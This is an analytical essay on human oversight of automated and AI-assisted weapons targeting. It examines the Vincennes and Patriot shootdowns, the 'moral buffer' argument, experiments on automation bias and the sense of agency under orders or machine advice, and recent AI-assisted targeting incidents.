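Fogarty recommended a study of how stress affects crews on ships with complex command systems. Crist went further and suggested battle simulations to measure how people perform when overloaded. In response, the Navy ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed an experimental display that showed the evidence for and against treating an aircraft as a threat.

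Applied to Flight 655, the idea gives something like this:

| What the aircraft did | Would an attacking fighter do this? | Would an airliner to Dubai? |
|---|---|---|
| Took off from Bandar Abbas | Yes | Yes |
| Flew towards the ship | Yes | Yes, since the ship was almost under the air route |
| Ignored the warnings | Yes | Quite possibly, since the pilot was busy and probably not listening to that frequency |
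| Sent only Mode III | Possibly, as a disguise | Yes |
| Climbed steadily | Possibly, but a dive would look more like an attack | Yes |

The crew gave heavy weight to the facts in the first three rows, but these were almost no help in identifying the aircraft, because both kinds would behave the same way. A display that only listed them as signs of a threat would have encouraged Rogers to fire. Displays need to show how well each fact distinguishes between the two possibilities. The climb was one of the more useful facts, but the large screens could not show it.

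Such a display also depends on its inputs. The false Mode II code would not have appeared if the display had drawn on the main computer, but it would have appeared as strong evidence for an F-14 if an operator had typed in what he heard on the voice circuit.

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the Aegis displays and give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The announcement does not show how many ships received new displays or whether their crews then made fewer mistakes. Fogarty proposed training that would have produced better evidence. In live missile exercises, some of the incoming drones would fly like airliners, close to simulated enemies, and crews would have to tell them apart.

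### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. In Iraq its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, but its batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, which armed forces call fratricide. This happened in March and April 2003, as Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports, not in 2004, as Cummings writes. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery but killed no one.

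The fullest public account of the causes comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The coded signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had worked very poorly. This fault was known from many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

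According to MIT Technology Review, icons at the control station showed operators what the computers had concluded. A missile icon looks the same whether the classification behind it is right or wrong. According to Cummings, the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the engagement went ahead unless operators vetoed the computer's solution within ten seconds.

They were also poorly prepared to question the system's output. The board found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied.

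The battery often had nobody else to ask. The board found that air-defence systems were far from routinely sharing and matching their data, although military planners tend to assume that they do. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

This much automation made sense for the threat the designers had in mind, a heavy missile attack that leaves no time for discussion. It also worked against the missiles that did come. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success.

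But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every missile. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000, which sounds like a very low error rate. Measured against the number of times Patriot fired, it looks quite different. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put fratricides at 18% of engagements, a rate it called unacceptable. The figure fits nine engagements of missiles and two of friendly aircraft:

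2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 0.18

As with the "90% accurate" classifier, a small error rate produced a large share of wrong results, here because friendly aircraft so outnumbered missiles.

The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The U.S. Army (2004) said it had already improved Patriot's performance and listed changes to hardware, software and procedures. More control is unlikely to help much without better software, displays and training, because an operator who gets 20 seconds instead of 10 but sees the same icon still has no reason to object. The board also said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed, so nobody knows how much each change would have helped to save the two aircraft.

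### Opposite errors

The two cases seem to call for opposite remedies. Rogers might not have fired if he had trusted the computer more and his crew less, whereas the Patriot operators needed to trust their computer less. A designer who learned only from the Vincennes might have built a system that operators trusted too much, as they did the Patriot.

Both sets of operators lacked a check that did not depend on the original mistake. On the Vincennes, the officer who advised Rogers on air defence had a console in front of him that showed the correct altitude. He passed on the report of a descent without looking at the console, because he had "no reason to doubt" the men who made the report. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached this conclusion independently. In Iraq, an operator who looked at the icon again saw the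 same classification that had caused the error.

Neither case shows how often such checks succeed, because investigators study engagements that end in disaster, not those an operator quietly stops. But the two cases do show that neither accurate sensors nor a person with a veto can guarantee a correct understanding of the target. Crowe recommended that a senior officer confirm any important report that changes the picture just before the captain fires. That officer would have to read the altitude himself, since the Vincennes crew would probably have repeated the same wrong answer if asked again.

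## Do screens and distance weaken an operator's sense of responsibility?

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries misidentified their targets. An operator who has the right facts can still feel that the decision is not really hers. She may be a thousand miles from the target, software may have recommended the strike, and her own part may be a single click. Mary Cummings, then an engineer at MIT, feared that such conditions would let people kill without properly considering what they were doing. She argued this in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and again in the 2006 paper that discusses the Vincennes.

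### The moral buffer

A moral buffer is an interface or an automated recommendation that lets people distance themselves morally from what they do. Cummings thinks that four things contribute to it:

- **Physical distance.** Someone who fires a missile from 1,000 miles away is nowhere near the people it kills.
- **Emotional distance.** Video screens and thermal sights can make an attack feel like a computer game.
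- **Treating machines as agents.** Airline pilots ask of their flight computer, "Why did it do that?" People who think of software as acting for itself may also think that it is to blame.
- **Treating recommendations as authority.** If the advice is usually right, following it becomes a habit, and the operator can tell herself that she only did what the system recommended.

Her example of misplaced authority is APACHE, a tool hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers wanted doctors to treat it as advice, but because its recommendations have been consistently accurate and doctors are overworked, a doctor could come to feel that the computer had made the decision to end life support. The doctor would also be overestimating the tool, which predicts well for groups of patients but less well for individuals.

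Moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the way people suspend their own conscience to do something reprehensible, happens in a person's mind, whereas the buffer is the object or procedure that makes it easier. Soldiers can disengage without any technology, for instance by thinking of the enemy as less than human, and an operator can use a remote weapon without disengaging at all. The argument therefore needs separate evidence that interfaces lower people's sense of responsibility and that people with a lower sense of responsibility decide differently.

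Cummings also describes a real planning tool for missile strikes, built on Microsoft Excel. Its users were probably mid-career officers with authority to choose targets, and its help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks the dog could make officers feel more detached from planning people's deaths, and argues that making the task seem fun is the wrong way to relieve their stress.

She cites no test of whether officers planned differently with the dog on the screen, and the dog probably had little effect. The developers may not have chosen it, since Excel came with animated helpers at the time, one of them a dog. In that case, designers of office software set the tone of a tool for planning missile strikes.

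### Milgram and Grossman

The evidence on distance comes mainly from two older sources. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a "learner", who was secretly working with the experimenter. Cummings reports that 70% of the volunteers refused when they could see the learner, but only 35% when the learner was in a remote place. The 35% figure agrees with the 65% obedience rate in Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. However, accounts of the experiments usually give the 70% figure for a version in which the volunteer also had to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate, and fewer people refused when the learner was merely in the same room. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of sight and touch, and a display cannot reproduce touch.

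Milgram thought that people at a distance know they are causing pain but don't feel it. He applied this to the bombardier, who can reasonably suppose that his bombs kill people but has no emotional response to their suffering. However, Milgram's experiments measured how often people refused an order that everyone should have refused. An operator may lawfully attack some targets but not others, so a display that simply made her refuse more often would not necessarily improve her judgement.

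The other source is Dave Grossman, a military psychologist who holds that soldiers resist killing less the further they are from their targets. According to Cummings, Grossman reports many refusals to kill in hand-to-hand combat and virtually none at long range. Historians dispute his broader claim that most soldiers resist killing, partly because he relies on S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian who wrote that only a minority of American infantrymen fired their weapons in the Second World War. Later historians found no records to support Marshall's figures.

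Even if refusals are rarer at long range, distance may not be the reason. A gunner miles behind the front also usually works in a crew, with an officer nearby, and cannot see whom he hits. Drones make it easier to separate these influences, because a drone pilot on another continent may watch the same family for days, whereas NATO's pilots over Kosovo were about 15,000 feet from the vehicles they bombed and saw them poorly. If an operator's sense of responsibility depends on how much she sees of the people she may kill, designers can influence it even when she is far away.

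### What orders do to the sense of agency

Psychologists have studied authority more directly by measuring the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an act and its effects. Asking people about this feeling encourages flattering answers, so researchers also measure it indirectly by having people estimate the time between an act and its effect. People judge that time to be shorter when they acted voluntarily than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain moved their finger, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

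Caspar and colleagues seated two participants face to face. One had two keys, marked "SHOCK" and "NO SHOCK", and earned extra money for giving the other a real, painful shock. In some rounds she chose freely, and in others an experimenter told her which key to press. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after each press, and she estimated the delay. Halfway through, the two swapped roles. In an earlier experiment of this kind with civilians, the average estimate was 367 milliseconds after a free choice and 426 after an order.

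Participants' ratings of their own responsibility changed even more. In *Only giving orders?*, participants rated it at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they followed orders, a very large effect (d = 1.37, where d is the difference in standard deviations and 0.8 counts as large). Participants who gave the orders rated theirs at 81.5%.

In 2020 the researchers repeated the experiment with Belgian soldiers:

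| Group | Participants | Did orders lengthen the time estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | 39 | Yes (d = 0.61) |
| First-year officer cadets, first study | 38 | No significant difference |
| First-year officer cadets, second study | 28 | No significant difference |
| Senior cadets, after about five years | 30 | Yes (d = 0.60) |
| Privates | 27 | No significant difference |

Orders didn't reduce the sense of agency of first-year cadets and privates, which Caspar and colleagues interpret as a bad sign. They think people who constantly obey come to experience even a free choice rather like an order, and that officer training reverses this by teaching people to answer for what they do. The brain's response to the tone fits their account, since it was strong in senior cadets even under orders and weak in privates even when they chose freely.

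The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that orders matter to civilians. The researchers scored each time estimate relative to that person's average, which removes any overall difference between people. They also compared different people at different stages instead of following the same cadets for five years. The senior cadets had master's degrees, while privates needed only an elementary school certificate.

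The victim sat across the table from the person pressing the key, who could see the victim's hand twitch. Everyone had felt the shocks beforehand. Orders still weakened the civilians' sense of agency, so designers would not remove the effect of authority just by removing distance. It made no difference whether the orders came from an army captain in uniform or a scientist in ordinary clothes. The experiment could not show whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse, because hardly anyone disobeyed.

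### What machine advice does

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) tested in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* whether a recommendation from software, which has no rank, has an effect similar to that of an order. Their 31 Belgian cadets played drone operators looking at a grid that showed allied troops and sometimes an enemy. If a cadet held fire, the enemy killed five allies. If she attacked, she might kill allies standing close by. For example, with 20 allies nearby and a 40% risk of killing them, an attack would kill eight allies on average, three more than holding fire.

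The cadets did the task with three kinds of help and then rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely):

| Help from the machine | Average rating |
|---|---|
| An outline around the danger area | 84 |
| The outline and a scale showing the risk to allies | 72 |
| The outline and a yes-or-no recommendation | 59 |

The rating fell even when the machine only calculated the risk and left the choice open. But the time estimates did not change with the kind of help, although an earlier flight-simulator experiment found that more automation weakened the sense of agency on that measure too. The cadets attacked about as often in all three conditions, and they chose the less costly option slightly more often with a recommendation than with the risk scale.

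In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to 36 cadets and officers. This time the scenarios included civilians, and participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide. After each decision they rated their responsibility, which averaged 69 with AI advice and 75 without it. This is a difference of six points on a 200-point scale, and both averages were close to the responsible end. The difference was fairly consistent from person to person, which is why the effect size was large. Partial eta squared was 0.25, meaning that the advice accounted for a quarter of the variation in ratings left after other effects were set aside. Having only 4 seconds lowered the ratings by another two or three points.

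These ratings are a poor guide to whether anyone had abandoned responsibility. If a machine did some of the work, a participant who claims slightly less credit or blame may just be describing what happened. Military participants in *Split-Second Decisions*, another drone experiment, also felt less responsible with AI advice, but they appeared to adjust their sense of responsibility when the advice was wrong. This suggests they were still paying attention to who had done what, even though the AI made them more likely to follow bad recommendations.

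Conversely, people can feel that a choice is their own after a machine has changed it. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen et al., 2025), a three-month experiment with 62 cadets, found that advice from a robot changed cadets' choices in moral dilemmas. When the robot then recommended putting civilians first, most of those cadets changed their choices again, often back to the original ones. Asked to explain their choices, they cited trust in their teammate, but also outcomes, the duty to protect people and their personal values. A cadet who gives such reasons may feel fully responsible, so a high responsibility rating does not show that she reached the decision independently.

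Civilian experiments about money provide better evidence that people act worse through a machine. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports on 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, who behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in sharing out money gave the other person less. More generous people were also more likely to involve it, perhaps because keeping the money would otherwise have troubled them more. If soldiers are similar, the most scrupulous operators might most want a machine between themselves and the decision. But these participants chose to use the AI and gained from it, whereas operators mostly use the software they are given and earn nothing extra for approving a strike.

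There is reasonable evidence that people treat machines as agents. Cummings relied on interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. More recently, participants from the United States, Japan and Germany in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* assigned moral responsibility to AI systems, including in military cases. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more when they think it has a mind. This makes the complaint about the cartoon dog more plausible, because giving a targeting system a face or a personality may also make it easier to blame. However, Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people saw the human rather than the AI as the cause, and blamed the human, for the same act. Participants in such experiments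 mostly judge other people's conduct, and an operator judging her own has more reason to blame the machine.

Real operators also share responsibility with each other. Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people feel less responsible for a task they do in a group, and the computer may come to feel like another member. This conflicts with the need for an independent check, which might have saved the airliner. A sensible compromise is to give each person a separate question to answer. A reviewer assigned to find out who lives in a building can't easily assume that somebody else has done it.

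### What drone crews experience

Distance seems to protect drone crews less than Grossman's account implies. Filler reports in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that long surveillance in high definition often produces a kind of intimacy with the person being watched. Crews then see what the weapon does to him, and some suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs. *Drones and the psyche*, an article from NATO's mountain warfare centre (MWCOE), draws on recent fighting in Ukraine, the South Caucasus and the Middle East to argue that drones have changed the psychological burden of combat without reducing it, adding moral pressure and mental fatigue.

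This is good evidence against the claim that distance reliably makes people indifferent. It is weaker evidence against the moral buffer, since someone can approve a strike too easily and be distressed by it afterwards. It also concerns people who watch video, whereas an officer who approves names from a list may never see any of the people on it. Her work is much closer to the missile planner's than to the drone pilot's. Filler himself worries that commanders in that position go through a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation procedures let them feel that violence is technically authorised and no longer their own act.

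Distance can also improve judgement. Fear distorted what soldiers saw at My Lai, and it probably did on the Vincennes. A drone pilot is in no danger, so she can often wait another hour to see who comes out of a house. Filler accepts that remote systems can allow more time for verification and reduce errors, but he thinks something is lost when only one side is at risk, because danger used to make people hesitate, and without it killing may become a matter of following procedure. His argument is the weaker one, at least for the protection of civilians. Danger was a reason to fire quickly on the Vincennes, and people who fear for their own lives have an additional reason to treat a doubtful contact as hostile.

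### Should a display make the consequences vivid?

One response to the moral buffer is to confront operators with what they are about to do. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the behavioural scientist Nils Köbis calls for interfaces that encourage people to think about the consequences of their instructions and make it harder to shift responsibility to the machine. He studies the delegation of everyday tasks to AI, and his advice is harder to apply to weapons because seeing the consequences can injure the operator.

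Designers can make consequences vivid by adding facts or emotional force, and the case for facts is much stronger. In the earlier example of the workshop with a family on its upper floor, if the screen shows that a patrol saw children at the window in June, the reviewer has a reason to refuse the strike. A photograph of one of the children may add very little information, although it could make her stop and look at the file again.

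Photographs also favour people who are in front of a camera. If a family never goes outside, there is no picture of them, and a reviewer who is used to seeing faces might assume the building is empty. Strong images can also make a reviewer less restrained. Footage of enemy fighters killing a captured soldier, for example, could make the reviewer more willing to approve an attack on a building whose status is in doubt. A designer who wanted to use emotion to protect civilians would have to choose which emotions to produce, and would therefore make part of the moral judgement for the reviewer.

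Showing operators the faces of people they might help to kill would be hard on the operators. A reviewer who examines 40 files a day would see perhaps a hundred such faces every day. Some reviewers would probably suffer, and others would learn not to look, which would defeat the purpose. Distress can be an appropriate response to killing, and an armed force should not aim for operators who feel nothing. But it would be wrong to use their distress as a safeguard when a plain statement of who is in the building could achieve most of the same effect.

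The military experiments with AI advice varied the advice and the time available, but not how much participants could see of the people at risk, so they do not settle how vivid a display should be. Until somebody tests that, the safer choice is a sober display that always states the known and suspected presence of civilians, and shows an image when it helps to establish a fact. After a strike, a reviewer cannot improve unless she learns whether her estimate of who was inside was right, but she can usually learn that from a written report without having to watch the footage.

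## How often do people follow wrong machine advice about using force?

Whether an operator stops an attack that software has wrongly recommended matters more to the people in the targeted building than how responsible she feels. How often people follow a machine's mistakes varies widely between experiments, depending on who took part, what they could check and how the researchers counted. Students in a simple flight simulation followed 65% of a computer's false prompts, while West Point cadets who had to identify aircraft followed about 8% of an algorithm's wrong recommendations.

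Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without seeking or heeding contrary evidence. It leads to errors of commission, in which an operator acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she misses something because the machine did not flag it. In the example of the workshop with a family upstairs, the reviewer makes an error of commission if she approves a strike the software recommends even though the file contains the patrol's note about children. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't look for civilians because the software, which usually warns of them, fails to do so this time. Either error kills the family, but in the first case the reviewer has a claim in front of her that she can check.

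### Students who trusted a computer over their gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment. The averages it reports match the percentages that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave for the published article.

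Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch several gauges and a map, and press a button when, for example, a gauge went into its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced such events and recommended what to press. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

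The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and six times it gave a prompt that the gauges or map contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the false prompts.

Cummings writes that 39 of 40 participants made errors of commission, and adds that they "almost always followed" wrong directives. The count is about right, but the gloss is wrong. The percentages in Skitka's report fit 39 students, distributed as follows:

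| False prompts followed, out of six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

All but one of them followed at least one false prompt, but only nine followed all six, and ten followed two or fewer.

Students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so removing it to prevent automation bias would have increased the total number of errors. In targeting, it is harder to accept automation bias in exchange for fewer total errors, because finding five more arms depots does not make up for bombing a home.

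Alberdi (2009) warns that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make errors of omission. The students had to watch the gauges while using a joystick, and the aid announced 94% of events, so watching the gauges less was partly a sensible use of attention. Drivers do something similar with much more at stake. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

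Alberdi also argues that training, the usual remedy, does not address every cause of such errors. Another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, supports this. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced the number of false prompts they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. Neither ordering them to verify every prompt nor adding the word "Verify" to the screen made a significant difference.

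Adding a second crew member did not help either, although both people were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot watched the same display and had 75 multiplication problems to solve. An armed force may gain just as little from adding a reviewer who watches the same screen and has a full workload.

### Does accountability make people check?

The students faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button, so they had little reason to check carefully. In a further experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required participants in flight simulations to justify their strategies and results. According to Cummings, these participants made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall.

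*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, tested trained pilots in airline-type cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Professional pilots may already feel answerable for their flying, so an experimenter's demand may add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the results, and it may just mean that careful pilots tend to describe themselves as accountable. Operators who approve attacks for a living resemble these pilots more than they resemble students, so an armed force should not expect much from a form that reminds them of their responsibility.

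Expertise does not reliably protect people either. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users.

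Mosier and colleagues also report that when the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" seeing cues that one would expect but that had not been there. An operator who sincerely says after a bad strike that she checked the imagery may therefore be wrong, much as several of the Vincennes crew were about the airliner's altitude.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a decision closer to the use of force. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

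The researchers reminded participants that their mistakes could cause children to suffer and die, but never told them whether their answers were right. The robot told participants that it was fallible and that the final decision was theirs.

| | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw | 62% | 67% |
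| Accuracy of first answers | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Participants in the laboratory were right 72% of the time. The robot disagreed with them regardless of whether they were right, so about 72% of its objections must have been wrong.

These figures are alarming, but participants had little evidence to check the robot's advice against. They had to rely on their memory of images shown for less than a second, and their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55%. Skitka's students, by contrast, ignored evidence when they followed a prompt that the gauges contradicted. In the online experiment, participants also rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. When there are only two possible answers, it makes sense to accept the answer of an adviser who really is more accurate than you. Participants' mistake was to believe that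 the robot was good at the task without being given any evidence that it was.

Participants did not learn the results, which could have shown them this. Many operators may also never find out who was in a building they helped to attack.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People deferred to a lifelike humanoid in 68% of disagreements, and to a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box in 65%. This evidence suggests that removing a cartoon helper from a targeting tool would barely reduce how often people defer to the tool, though there may be other reasons to remove it.

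### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024), a much larger study, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was as likely to be wrong as right. Mistakes had no consequences, so the stakes were lower than in the missile experiments.

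Participants changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. Since the advice was random, it must have contradicted them about half the time. If they never changed an answer that the advice confirmed, they followed the advice in about 46% of disagreements. This is less often than in the missile experiments, perhaps because they could still see part of the aircraft.

Horowitz and Kahn, who were mainly interested in experience with AI, combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with no background in AI distrust it, those with a little overestimate it, and those with a lot know its limits.

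The differences are modest, and few people were near the top, with only 25 participants answering both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. More importantly, changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, since half of the advice was right. Better evidence comes from people who did badly in practice rounds. Among them, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

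Skill at the task had a separate effect. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers on an algorithm's advice about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. A targeting analyst who knows the district may therefore resist bad advice better than one who only knows how the software works, although no experiment described here tested this.

### West Point cadets

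Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following an algorithm's wrong advice, compared with 18.2% for the others.

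The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they said testing was still under way (4.6%). Among the young civilians, the two rates were nearly the same.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but don't claim to have proved it. The civilians had taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and they came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would make an error, and the gap between the groups remained unexplained after the researchers allowed for both. Being in the military is evidently not enough to prevent such errors, since the military participants in *Split-Second Decisions* became more likely to follow bad recommendations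 when an AI gave them.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials (229 of 516), which it calls algorithm aversion, and that civilians did so just as often. This rate appears misleading because only about half of the trials had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

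A rough correction is possible. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, the trials divide like this:

| Advice from the algorithm | Trials | Contradicted the cadet | Cadet changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 258 | about 59 | 29 |
| Wrong | about 258 | about 199 | 20 |

On this estimate, cadets accepted about half of the algorithm's advice when it would have corrected them, and only a tenth when it would have misled them. The difference is encouraging, because people who merely distrusted machines would have rejected both kinds of advice equally often. But the cadets still missed about half of the corrections they needed.

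### Current AI and time pressure

The algorithm in these aircraft experiments gave a one-word verdict, whereas current language models give reasons in fluent prose. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how people reason when they can consult generative AI. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked through an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

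Participants did far better when the AI was accurate than when it was faulty (Cohen's h = 0.81, roughly equivalent to the difference between getting 70% and 31% of the answers right). Consulting the AI also made them more confident, even after they had made errors. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence deferred to the AI more often.

*There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), a newspaper opinion piece, reports an experiment in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of following a faulty answer. Tripling the odds raises the probability by less than a factor of three. If someone would follow a wrong answer half of the time without a limit, the odds are 1 to 1, and tripling them gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

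Without AI, people did worse under time pressure, and accurate AI made up for some of the loss. But Shaw and Nave emphasise that faulty AI reduced accuracy with or without a time limit. Paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback didn't remove this effect either. More time may therefore help, but it is unlikely to be enough.

There is less evidence about haste in military tasks. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often, but these rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as giving people less time. The puzzles also differ from a reviewer's task because they have a single right answer that anyone can work out by thinking harder. A reviewer needs evidence to tell whether a family has moved into a workshop, and a short deadline may leave her no time to request it.

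### When refusing the machine kills civilians

If all machine advice were advice to attack, designers could protect civilians by making operators suspicious of it. But software can also warn that a building has become a school or that an aircraft is following a civil air route. Whether it is dangerous to follow or refuse the advice depends on what the machine recommends:

| | The machine recommends attacking | The machine recommends holding fire |
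|---|---|---|
| The advice is wrong and the operator follows it | Civilians may die | A lawful target escapes |
| The advice is right and the operator refuses it | A lawful target escapes | Civilians may die |

Letting a target escape can also cost lives, including civilian lives if the target is a rocket crew about to fire on a town. A general instruction to distrust the software would therefore reduce deaths from mistaken strikes but increase deaths caused by targets that escape.

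The crew of the Vincennes misreported correct data from Aegis, which shows that people can kill civilians by failing to use accurate information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of the aircraft as an airliner. Fogarty's investigation does not support this, because Aegis gave the crew no recommendation that they could have rejected.

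Holbrook's participants were somewhat less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than the other way round, which is the safer tendency. Designers could reinforce it by asking operators for more evidence to override a warning about civilians than to reject a proposed target. But if the system warns about civilians in almost every file, operators may learn to dismiss the warnings as routine.

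### What rate should a designer assume?

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. If reviewers approve wrong proposals as often as Skitka's students followed false prompts, they would approve about 33 of the 50. At the cadets' rate, they would approve about four. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a real targeting headquarters, because the experiments used students, cadets, volunteers and pilots in simulations, and none studied officers who review real files for hours at a time.

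The cadets and Holbrook's participants also had to give their own answers before they received any advice, whereas an operator often sees the machine's label first and may never form a view of her own. The cadets' 8% could therefore be too optimistic for her.

Researchers also have their machines give wrong advice far more often than an army would tolerate. In the aircraft experiments, half of the advice was wrong. People may check a machine less when it is more reliable. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

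Better software can therefore produce less benefit than its designers expect. If 10% of its proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, 2% of all proposals are wrong and get approved. Suppose that engineers halve the share of wrong proposals to 5%, and that reviewers come to trust the software and now catch only 60% of its mistakes:

0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02

The share of wrong approvals is still 2%. If the better software also doubles the number of proposals, twice as many wrong attacks go ahead.

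## What did human review catch and miss in recent AI-assisted targeting?

Experiments don't show how reviewers behave in a real headquarters, but reports from recent operations provide some evidence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, and officials stopped the operation when aircraft were already in the air. In Gaza, an Israeli intelligence officer described reviews of machine-marked targets that took about 20 seconds. Like the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, these cases don't provide an error rate, but they can show the step at which a fact was lost.

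### What is known about Minab

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is much stronger than the evidence about why it happened. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Two unnamed officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said a preliminary military investigation had also found the United States responsible. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it, and his government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

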